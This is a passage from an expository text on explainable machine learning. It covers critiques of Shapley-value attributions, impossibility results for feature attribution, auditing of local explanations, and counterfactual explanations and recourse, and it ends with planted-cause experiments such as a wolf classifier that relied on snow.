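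### The largest score can go to an irrelevant feature

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) describe a model with four features, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 only if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1. All sixteen inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent. The decision to explain is the model's output of 0 for the input (0,0,0,0).

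Suppose a lender's software refers an application to a human reviewer (output 1) if the applicant has no account with the lender ($x_1 = 0$) and shows exactly one of three warning signs. One applicant has no account and none of the signs, so the software does not refer her application. The absence of all three signs guarantees this result, whether or not she has an account.

Marques-Silva and Huang make this idea precise. A set $S$ of features guarantees the output for an input $v$ if

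$$f(x) = f(v) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ with } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S.$$

The set is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from guaranteeing the output. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, the three warning signs form the only minimal set. Two absent signs are not enough, because the software would refer someone who had no account and showed the third sign. The account is therefore irrelevant to this decision.

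Its Shapley value is still the largest in absolute terms. With four features, the Shapley value is the simple average of a feature's effects when it is added first, second, third and last.

| Features already known | Change in expected output from adding the account | Average change from adding one warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.188 | +0.063 |
| 1 | +0.250 | +0.042 |
| 2 | +0.250 | −0.083 |
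| 3 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +0.172 | −0.120 |

Three of the sixteen inputs lead to a referral, so the expected output is 3/16 when nothing is known. Learning that the applicant has no account doubles it to 3/8, which gives the first entry for the account. Once all three warning signs are known to be absent, the account makes no difference, so its entry is zero. The average also includes the first three rows, which describe what someone would expect before seeing all three signs.

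### Unused features and irrelevant features

The account is irrelevant to this decision, but it does matter to the model. If the applicant had shown one warning sign, the software would have referred her without an account and passed her over with one. An unused feature would be irrelevant to every decision, because its value never affects the output, whatever the other inputs are.

The marginal version of the Shapley value gives a score of zero to every feature the model does not use. The example is consistent with this, but it shows that a feature the model does use can get a nonzero score even when it is irrelevant to the decision being explained. On this view, the Shapley value and the test of relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them does not necessarily mean that either is wrong.

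Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) list this objection among possible criticisms in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* and answer it. They see no meaning the scores could have that would keep them from misleading people when the top score goes to a feature with no part in the decision. They also point to promises by the method's advocates, such as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Finally, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the output, so someone who wants to change the decision never needs to change an irrelevant feature.

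The objection describes the scores correctly, but the critics are right that people may misread them. "Influence on the prediction" can refer to the model's predictions in general or to the one under discussion, and the example rules out the second reading. The score still has a meaning, which its sign helps to convey. The account's score is positive, so having no account counted towards a referral that did not happen, and the missing warning signs outweighed it. That is a fair description of how the software works. But someone who sees only a list of features ordered by the size of their scores would wrongly conclude that her lack of an account was the main reason the software did not refer her.

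Marques-Silva and Huang reject the appeal to signs, arguing that the account has no role in keeping or changing the output. A smaller example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that signs do not always help. The model has two features, again independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
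| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input (1,1), the value of $x_1$ alone guarantees the output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. Fixing $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so $x_1$ gets a Shapley value of 0, and $x_2$ gets the whole difference of 0.25 between the output and the average. Someone who reads the scores as reasons would conclude that $x_2$ raised the output and $x_1$ did nothing.

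Two queries give a better answer, because changing $x_1$ to 0 moves the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing $x_2$ to 0 leaves it at 1. In the referral example, four queries would show that changing any one of the warning signs could change the decision, but changing the account could not. Changing one feature at a time can still miss features that matter only in combination. In the worst case, an auditor with only black-box access must try every combination of values, and thirty yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations.

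### How common reversed rankings are

The search for such examples began when Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the output of the SHAP software with exact Shapley values, which had just become feasible to compute for certain models. The two rankings almost never matched. While looking for an independent standard, Huang and Marques-Silva noticed that the exact values also disagreed with relevance, so better approximation would not remove the disagreement.

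Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every function of four yes-or-no features except the two that always return the same output. That left 65,534 functions with sixteen inputs each, or 1,048,544 decisions.

| Finding | Functions with at least one such decision | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
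| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and both scores have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature gets a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The figures for functions look worse than those for decisions because a function counts if even one of its sixteen decisions is bad. The third row is also relevant to the argument about signs, because in almost nine out of ten decisions with a reversed ranking, every reversed pair either has scores with opposite signs or includes a relevant feature with a score of zero. Reading the signs would therefore prevent many of the mistakes, but not all.

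Most of these functions do not resemble anything a developer would build, so Huang and Marques-Silva also examined two decision trees that others had published. One tree diagnoses meningitis from nine features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of its 768 possible inputs, or 19.7%. The same happened for 82 of 486 inputs, or 16.8%, in the other tree, which judges whether fruit is ripe. For five models built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The percentages for the trees count every possible input equally, so they do not estimate how many real patients would receive a misleading ranking.

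One input to the meningitis tree shows how a reversal happens. The patient is over five, lives in a rural area, is not vomiting and has no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin). Age together with either area or the absence of vomiting guarantees the tree's output of 1. Petechiae are irrelevant here, but their absence gets a score of −0.143, while area and vomiting get 0.045 each. Elsewhere in the tree, the presence of petechiae is enough to guarantee an output of 1. Their absence rules out that path and lowers the expected output, even though this patient reaches the same output by another path.

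In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that functions with these problems exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three. The proof constructs examples but does not show how common they are among large models trained on real data, for which exact Shapley values usually require too much computation. Létoffé and colleagues report further examples with continuous features and outputs, including a model whose output never jumps, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no features.

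### A repaired Shapley value

The criticism has softened since 2023, when Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. They published a revised version of their argument as *Explainability Is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. A year later, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argued that people need not give up Shapley values after all. They put the blame on the quantity that the formula divides among the features, which is the model's expected output. Their replacement for the expected output is

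$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the output,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same. In the referral example, $v(S)$ becomes 1 only when $S$ contains all three warning signs. Each sign then gets a score of 1/3 and the account gets 0. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. A feature's new score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

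*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) includes a proof that the new scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. They also depend on what the model does with every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur, so one unrealistic input can make a feature count as relevant. The marginal version also depends on combinations that never occur.

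A guarantee is also hard to check from outside the model. An algorithm with access to the internals can check it quickly for some types of model. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues propose checking it only on a sample of inputs. A set of values then passes if no sampled case contradicts the guarantee. This works with black-box access, but a set can also pass because the sample is too sparse. For example, if nobody else in the sample has exactly the same income, income appears to guarantee the decision by itself.

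Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from the new scores with those from SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that gives the most weight to the top features and equals 1 when the rankings agree. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on census data, and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal in practice, but these results don't establish which ranking is right, because Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading when it disagrees with relevance. Someone who wants to know how a feature shifts the model's output on average has no reason to accept that definition.

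### Why a score may not show which way the output will move

A user might set relevance aside and ask the more modest question of whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods, which share two properties, cannot be relied on to answer it.

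- **Completeness** means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a comparison group.
- **Linearity** means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a comparison input to the actual one, averages the gradient for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the feature.

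Each property sounds desirable, but together they leave no freedom in a simple case. Suppose that only feature $j$ affects the output, through some function $g$. By linearity, the other features get nothing. By completeness, feature $j$ must get the entire difference:

$$\phi_j = g(x_j) - E\bigl[g(X_j)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side compares the function's height at this person's value with its average height over the comparison group. It does not include the slope at this person's value. We can therefore keep the function fixed near that value and still produce any score by changing the function elsewhere, which changes the average.

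This example uses four models that use only income, an applicant who earns 40,000 dollars, and a comparison group of two people who earn 20,000 and 60,000 dollars. Each model's output follows a straight line from each listed income to the next.

| Model | Output at 20 | Output at 39 | Output at 40 | Output at 41 | Output at 60 | Score of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 0 |
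| B | 50 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 30 | +20 |

Income has a score of 0 in models A, B and C, although a slightly higher income would raise the output of A, lower that of B and leave that of C unchanged. Model D behaves identically to model B for incomes near 40,000, but income has a positive score in D, even though a slightly higher income would lower its output.

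Suppose a rule uses the scores to predict whether the output rises or falls. The rule may be random, outputting "rises" with probability $p$. Models A and B produce the same scores, so $p$ must be the same for both. The rule is right about A with probability $p$ and right about B with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1, the same as for a coin toss. The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues extends this argument to any two kinds of behaviour near the input, and to any rule that uses only the scores from a complete and linear method.

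The theorem assumes that some of the comparison group lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, since otherwise there is nowhere to reshape the function. It also assumes that the model belongs to a class that includes the reshaped functions. These consist of a few flat or sloping pieces, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. Unlike the theorem on unstable rankings for correlated features, this one requires neither correlation between features nor retraining.

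"No better than guessing" describes what a rule can guarantee for every model in the class, so a user who knows more about the model can do better. The lender's model from the first section is linear, so dividing a feature's Shapley value by the person's difference from the average gives the feature's slope. For the refused applicant's income, this gives the correct slope, −20 ÷ (40 − 50) = 2. Her debt equals the average, so the calculation is zero divided by zero and doesn't give the slope.

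Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem can occur in randomly chosen models, not only in the worst case. They consider functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. For certain comparison groups, the score and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter but fewer than half of cases.

People do rely on scores in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how well patients survive. Model A shows why this inference is unsafe.

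### Tests on eight datasets

The scores might still work for networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and picked 20 test cases per dataset. Five of the datasets were tables, on the origin of wines, credit approval, chess results, proteins in bacteria and the age of shellfish, and the other three were sets of images.

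For each case, they queried the network while moving one feature at a time through 20 values, up to a tenth of its full range in either direction, and holding everything else fixed. This showed whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then checked how well the scores predicted these facts, trying 40 cut-offs for what counted as a high score.

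SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Three methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, including LIME and the plain gradient, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the networks trained on them were fairly simple. On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing. Changing the size of the neighbourhood made little difference.

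The test of direction used the crude rule that a score above the cut-off meant raising the feature would raise the output. This rule follows common practice, but it can fail even for the lender's linear model, where the refused applicant's income scored −20 although a higher income would help her. Some of the poor results may therefore come from the rule. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from the average might have worked better on the simpler networks, although the theorem rules out a general guarantee for that method too. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, but users seldom ask about single pixels.

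### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which change is of interest and querying the model about it. They did this in their own experiment to establish the ground truth, and it takes little work for a few features. In the table above, one query at an income of 41,000 dollars distinguishes models A, B and C.

A single query might miss a change that appears only at certain values, so they also work out how many are enough. The calculation needs a limit $L$ on how steeply the output can change. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether moving one feature by up to $\delta$ can shift the output by at least $\varepsilon$. The auditor tries $n$ random values in that range and reports an effect if any of them shifts the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

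$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If the fraction $2\varepsilon/L\delta$ is 0.1, for example, 22 queries are enough for a 90% chance of detection. Without a limit on steepness, any finite number of queries could miss a narrow spike.

The number of queries an auditor needs generally grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark on an X-ray that covers ten pixels. An auditor needs roughly 20,000 queries to find out, with a detection rate above 90%, whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%.

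These failures arise from compressing a model's behaviour into one number per feature, not from black-box access. Models with opposite behaviour can receive the same number. Integrated Gradients fails in the same way as SHAP, even though it uses the model's gradients and so requires white-box access. The queries that succeed need only black-box access.

### Checking explanations that someone else provides

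In the cases so far, the person who wants an explanation can compute it, but a rejected job applicant usually can't. The company runs the model, chooses the explanation method and sends out the results, and it benefits from explanations that make its hiring look fair. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how much data outsiders would need to check whether such explanations describe the model at all.

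One framework treats an explanation as a region around a case and a simple rule meant to imitate the model inside that region. A lender might say, "We refuse applicants with incomes between 38,000 and 42,000 dollars and debts above 11,000." The Anchors method produces explanations of this form. LIME and gradient methods imply a region and a linear rule without stating the region's borders. Shapley values don't fit the framework, because they specify neither a region nor a rule.

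An explanation's local error is the share of cases inside its region where the rule and the model disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the provider's explanations have a local error above some tolerance. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each, much as applicants might pool their letters.

One applicant's letter can be checked only against other applicants in the same region. If a region covers one applicant in a thousand, a sample of a thousand will contain about one such person, which is too few to estimate an error rate. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region that the provider uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With too few cases, any auditing procedure will be wrong at least a third of the time for some combination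 of model and explanations. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to $1/\lambda$, apart from smaller factors, so the number needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest region.

More features require more data because regions tend to shrink. If a region keeps half of the population on each feature and the features are independent, ten features leave about one person in a thousand and twenty leave about one in a million. A provider could use larger regions, but a simple rule may not be accurate across them.

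Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this trade-off between a local rule's accuracy and the share of cases it covers can be unavoidable. In their example, the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to the other class. A linear rule approximates the model within a ball around a point on the outer sphere. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much inside it for a flat boundary to separate the classes. If it is small, it contains few cases. With $d$ features, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or the ball contains at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of all cases. That maximum is about one case in 20,000 for ten features and less than one in a billion for twenty.

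They expect regions to be extremely small for image classifiers too, since an explanation that highlights the pixels of one photograph will hardly apply to any other. They infer this from how the methods work and did not measure it. For tables with few features, they think Anchors can give explanations an auditor could check. Even a successful check would show only that the rules match the model, and a provider could still choose accurate rules that hide what matters.

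Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants and campaign groups who see only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that the explanations are honest, and that auditors of complex models need more access. Their auditor can't choose the inputs, so the extra access could be black-box access as defined here rather than access to the model's internals. An auditor who can choose inputs doesn't have to wait for other applicants to fall into the right region. To test the lender's statement, the auditor can generate realistic applicants with incomes between 38,000 and 42,000 dollars and debts above 11,000, submit them, and count how many the model approves. About 400 queries are enough to estimate the local error to within five percentage points, however rare these applicants are in the population. The auditor still has to know what realistic applicants in that region look like,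 and the provider has to answer with the same model it uses for real decisions.

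## Counterfactual explanations and the causes readers infer from them

Attribution scores can mislead because each one combines the effects of many possible changes to the input into a single number. A counterfactual explanation instead describes one change that would have led to a different decision, and anyone with black-box access can check it with a single query. But a reader can still draw false conclusions about both the model and the world from a counterfactual that passes this check.

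### Searching for the nearest input with a different decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to people without describing a model's internal workings. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time.

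Their method searches for the altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the person's actual input, $f(x')$ is the model's output for the altered input $x'$, and $y'$ is the desired output, such as the lowest score that wins approval. The squared term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes missing that output, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two inputs. The software finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck at a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. They suggest offering the different results as alternative explanations.

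To measure distance, they divide each feature's change by a measure of how much that feature varies, and add up the results:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the median of the distances between each person's value and the feature's median.

The choice of distance can determine which features the explanation mentions, even when the possible explanations are all true of the same model. The refused applicant from the first section would have got her loan with 3,000 dollars more income or 2,000 dollars less debt. Suppose the median absolute deviation, in thousands of dollars, is 10 for income and 2 for debt. Raising her income by 3 then gives a distance of 0.3 and cutting her debt by 2 gives a distance of 1, so the explanation will mention income. If the deviation of debt were 8, cutting the debt would give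 a distance of only 0.25, and the explanation would mention debt. With plain squared differences, the nearest solution changes both features, raising income by about 920 dollars and cutting debt by about 1,380.

Despite the title of their paper, Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with a gradient-based optimiser, which requires white-box access, although the person who receives the explanation needs no access to the model. Other methods only need to query the model. For example, the growing-spheres method of Laugel and colleagues tries random inputs at increasing distances from the original until one gets a different decision.

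If the search finds the nearest input that changes the model's decision, the explanation never includes a feature the model doesn't use. Undoing the change to such a feature would leave the output the same and shorten the distance, so the input would not have been the nearest. Conditional Shapley values, however, can give credit to unused features. When a nearest counterfactual misleads people about the model itself, it is usually because it leaves out something that mattered.

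### What a true counterfactual can leave out

If a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 30 or savings of at least 10, again in thousands, it will refuse an applicant with an income of 28 and savings of 8. Raising either by 2 would reverse the refusal. The lender could truthfully tell her that an income of 30 would have been enough, but she may conclude that her savings played no part. The two changes are equally small in dollars, so their size gives the software no basis for choosing which to report. A lender that would rather not discuss one of the features could mention only the other.

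Listing both changes would solve the problem here, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. But the full list can be long. If a lender approved anyone who passed at least five of ten tests, an applicant who failed all ten could be approved by passing any of 252 different sets of five. Someone has to choose which ones to show, and the closest counterfactual is not always the one people find most useful. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with 20 crowdworkers in which the explanation people preferred matched the one chosen by proximity in only 63.81% of cases.

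Omissions matter most when the missing feature is race or sex. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. For each of five students, they looked for changes to these inputs that would have produced an average prediction. The changes for the three white students involved only the LSAT score, while those for the two black students also included being white.

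An auditor who saw only the white students' explanations would find no sign that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn against reading the explanations symmetrically. With distances like theirs, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

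### Acting on a counterfactual

Applicants who try to follow a counterfactual explanation usually have to make assumptions that go beyond it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who has 4,000 dollars in her account and learns that she would have got a loan with 14,000. She plans to save 5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that the model will still approve her at 34, and probably also that having more than 14,000 will do no harm. Neither assumption follows from the explanation, and both could be false if the model has an irregular boundary between approval and refusal.

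These assumptions are about the model, so its owner can check them. Günther and colleagues propose that providers check them and attach the results to the explanation. In their example, with a decision tree trained on German credit data, the lender tells an applicant to build up savings of 100 marks. The lender adds that the advice holds for any higher amount as long as she does not open a checking account, and that a change in her job or number of dependants may alter the decision.

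As the car loan in the first section showed, an applicant can know the model without knowing what else will change when she follows the advice. Suppose the income-or-savings lender also requires at least a year in the current job, and the applicant has been in hers for three years. An income of 30 would still have been enough. To earn it, she moves to a new employer who pays her 31, applies again two months later and gets another refusal. The counterfactual raised her income but kept her three years of employment, which changing jobs reset to zero.

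Features can also affect one another. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of an applicant with a salary of 75,000 dollars and savings of 25,000. The model approves people whose salary plus five times their savings reaches 225,000, but her total is 200,000. People in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases their savings.

| Course of action | Salary | Savings | Salary + 5 × savings |
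|---|---|---|---|
| Raise salary, hold savings fixed | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Raise savings, hold salary fixed | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Raise salary and let savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

If she followed the counterfactual in the first row, she would look for another 25,000 dollars of salary when 10,000 would be enough. In other cases, the side effects of following the advice can cancel its benefit. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team that moves its rice to higher ground because a counterfactual predicts a better yield there. Higher ground is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

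They prove that people who change exactly the features mentioned in a counterfactual can in general count on reaching the profile it describes only if none of those features affects any other feature. In the salary example, an applicant who ends up with a different profile may still get the loan, but the counterfactual can't guarantee it.

### Adding a causal model

Karimi and colleagues propose to search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input:

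$$A^* = \arg\min_{A}\ \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x_A) \neq h(x).$$

Here $h$ is the model's decision, $A$ is a set of changes the person can make, and $x_A$ is her profile after those changes have had their effects. Finding $x_A$ requires a structural causal model of her circumstances. The calculation for the applicant with a salary of 75,000 has three steps.

1. Work out what is particular to her. The savings rule predicts 22,500, and she has 25,000, so she has 2,500 more than the rule predicts.
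2. Set her salary to the new value of 85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her savings become 30% of 85,000 plus her extra 2,500, which is 28,000.

The method also distinguishes features people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only through something else, such as a credit score, and those people can't change, such as race.

In a test on German credit data, a classifier labeled a 32-year-old man a risky customer. He had asked to borrow 1,938 dollars over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting until he was 38. The method of Karimi and colleagues recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 people with unfavourable decisions, the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than their method with one type of classifier and 65% more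 with another. Karimi and colleagues measured effort by adding up the changes a person would have to make, each as a share of the feature's range.

Karimi and colleagues calculated these savings within an assumed causal model. They specified which features affect which, fitted the equations to the data by linear regression, and did not test whether real borrowers who followed the advice would end up as predicted. The guarantee holds only if the causal graph and the equations are correct and no unmeasured factor influences several features at once. They acknowledge that people rarely know the true causal model. A follow-up, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach to this problem. The original method also treats each action as a change to a single feature, so it does not cover a new job that changes both income and length of employment.

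Karimi and colleagues reply that ordinary counterfactual advice also rests on causal assumptions, either that features do not affect one another or that people can change one feature and hold the rest fixed without extra effort. This is a good reply, because those assumptions are often less plausible than a rough causal model and the person receiving the advice never sees them.

Some uses of a counterfactual need no causal model. Wachter and colleagues left one out partly so that people could spot errors in their records. If a clerk typed an applicant's income as 28 when it was 30, correcting the entry changes only that entry, as the counterfactual describes.

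### Beliefs about what causes a higher salary

People often use "if only" statements to express causes, so they may take a counterfactual about a model's prediction as a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this in two experiments with 364 people in all.

In the first experiment, 93 participants imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine features. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from high pay, and a few, such as owning an office plant, seem unrelated to it. Tešić and Hahn randomly divided the participants into three groups.

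- The control group heard nothing about AI.
- The prediction group learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group also saw a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with that feature to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. Tešić and Hahn used the recommendation to measure causal belief, because someone can expect penthouse tenants to be rich without thinking that renting a penthouse makes people rich.

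Seeing the prediction alone did not significantly change participants' recommendations, but seeing the counterfactuals raised them above those of both other groups. Expectations were higher in the prediction group than in the control group, and the counterfactuals did not raise them significantly further. So the explanations seem to have made participants more willing to act on a feature without making them think it a better predictor. Recommendations about the two most plausible causes, an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, did not differ significantly between groups, perhaps because they were already high.

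The effect was small, and Tešić and Hahn judged that the experiment had too few participants. They repeated it with 271 people and warned half of them that AI systems learn correlations, that a feature correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause one, and that the same caution applies to the explanations. Without the warning, seeing counterfactuals again raised people's recommendations above those of the other two groups. This time, seeing only the prediction also raised them above the control group's, so the explanations may not be the only source of the mistake. The warning lowered the recommendations of people who saw counterfactuals to about the level of those who saw only the prediction.

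The experiments are good evidence that counterfactual explanations can give people mistaken beliefs about the world. They do not show mistaken beliefs about the model, because Tešić and Hahn did not ask participants what the AI system did. Within the story, every explanation was true. A participant who concluded that Tom should buy an office plant was mistaken, even though the system's prediction did depend on office plants.

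The design also does not show how much the counterfactual wording matters. The explanation group learned that each feature could reverse the prediction, which the prediction group did not know. Similar information in another form, such as a list of scores, might have had the same effect, but no group received it.

### Beliefs about the model

*Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) reviews experiments in which the wording did matter. In one scenario, a drunk driver crashes into a man who is driving home by an unusual route. Participants tended to say that the crash would not have happened if the man had taken his usual route, but that the drunk driver caused it. Byrne argues that people complete an "if only" sentence with something they can easily imagine being different, and a "because" sentence with a strong cause. A listener who treats the two sentences as equivalent may therefore mistake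 a detail that is easy to imagine differently for the main cause.

According to Byrne's review, people also rate counterfactual explanations of AI decisions as more helpful than causal ones, but both kinds improve their predictions of those decisions equally compared with no explanation. The four experiments in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* show how to compare ratings with understanding. Participants saw a series of cases with the AI system's decisions and explanations, rated the explanations, and then predicted the system's decisions in new cases.

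The most direct evidence of mistakes about the model comes from Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. All nine understood from a counterfactual explanation what to change. But seven also assumed that the features in the smallest change were the most important ones for the original score. The income-or-savings lender's letter could lead readers to make the same mistake. Four participants used the direction in which the counterfactual changed a feature to infer whether its current value had helped or hurt.

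The participants misread attributions too. Four of the nine thought a feature's score showed what would happen if its value changed, although SHAP scores can't be relied on for that, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Researchers make similar mistakes. Sarpong and Commey list three claims that have appeared in published applied papers:

- that a feature caused a prediction;
- that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution score;
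- that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They object that all three claims need strong assumptions about how the data arose. The claim about the underlying phenomenon does, but anyone who can query the model can test the other two directly.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct their mistakes. When Xuan and colleagues showed the interviewees several types of explanation side by side, some took apparent agreement between them as proof that their first reading was right. The researchers then ran an online experiment without counterfactuals on 316 people. Half saw SHAP scores, and half saw curves showing how the model's output would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed fixed. Some questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to these was "cannot tell from this explanation".

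| Help before the test | Correct on unanswerable questions, SHAP scores | Correct on unanswerable questions, curves |
|---|---|---|
| A brief note on what the explanation shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that explains what it cannot show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also supplies a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants could not use the chatbot during the test, so the improvement came from what they had learned. They also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, which suggests they had not simply learned to always choose "cannot tell".

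The low scores in the first row may exaggerate how badly people misunderstand the curves. Xuan and colleagues marked participants wrong if they used a curve's steepness to judge which features had the biggest impact on a score. But one legitimate meaning of importance is how much the output changes when a feature changes, and the curves show this. Some participants may have given a reasonable answer to a different question from the one the researchers intended.

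## Experiments with a planted cause: whether methods and their users find it

Experiments on readers can show that people misread explanations, but not whether the explanations identify the right cause. To test that, researchers build a model whose decisions have a known cause. They plant a signal in the training data, such as a mark that appears on pictures of only one class, and train the model on that data. After checking that the model relies on the signal, they see whether an explanation reveals this. Some researchers also show the explanations to people who know nothing about the signal and ask whether they would trust the model.

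### A wolf classifier that relied on snow

Part of LIME's reputation comes from an early experiment of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow or the background. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow or background.

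LIME identified the right cause here, and almost all the students noticed it. But the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. Snow is also easy to see and name, and nearly half of the students had thought of it without the explanations.

In another of their experiments, crowdworkers chose between the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and a version trained after the researchers had removed many such words. The first labeled 94.0% of unseen posts correctly and the second 88.6%, but on religious websites the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Workers who saw explanations were good at picking the second classifier, even though the first did better on unseen posts.

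### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

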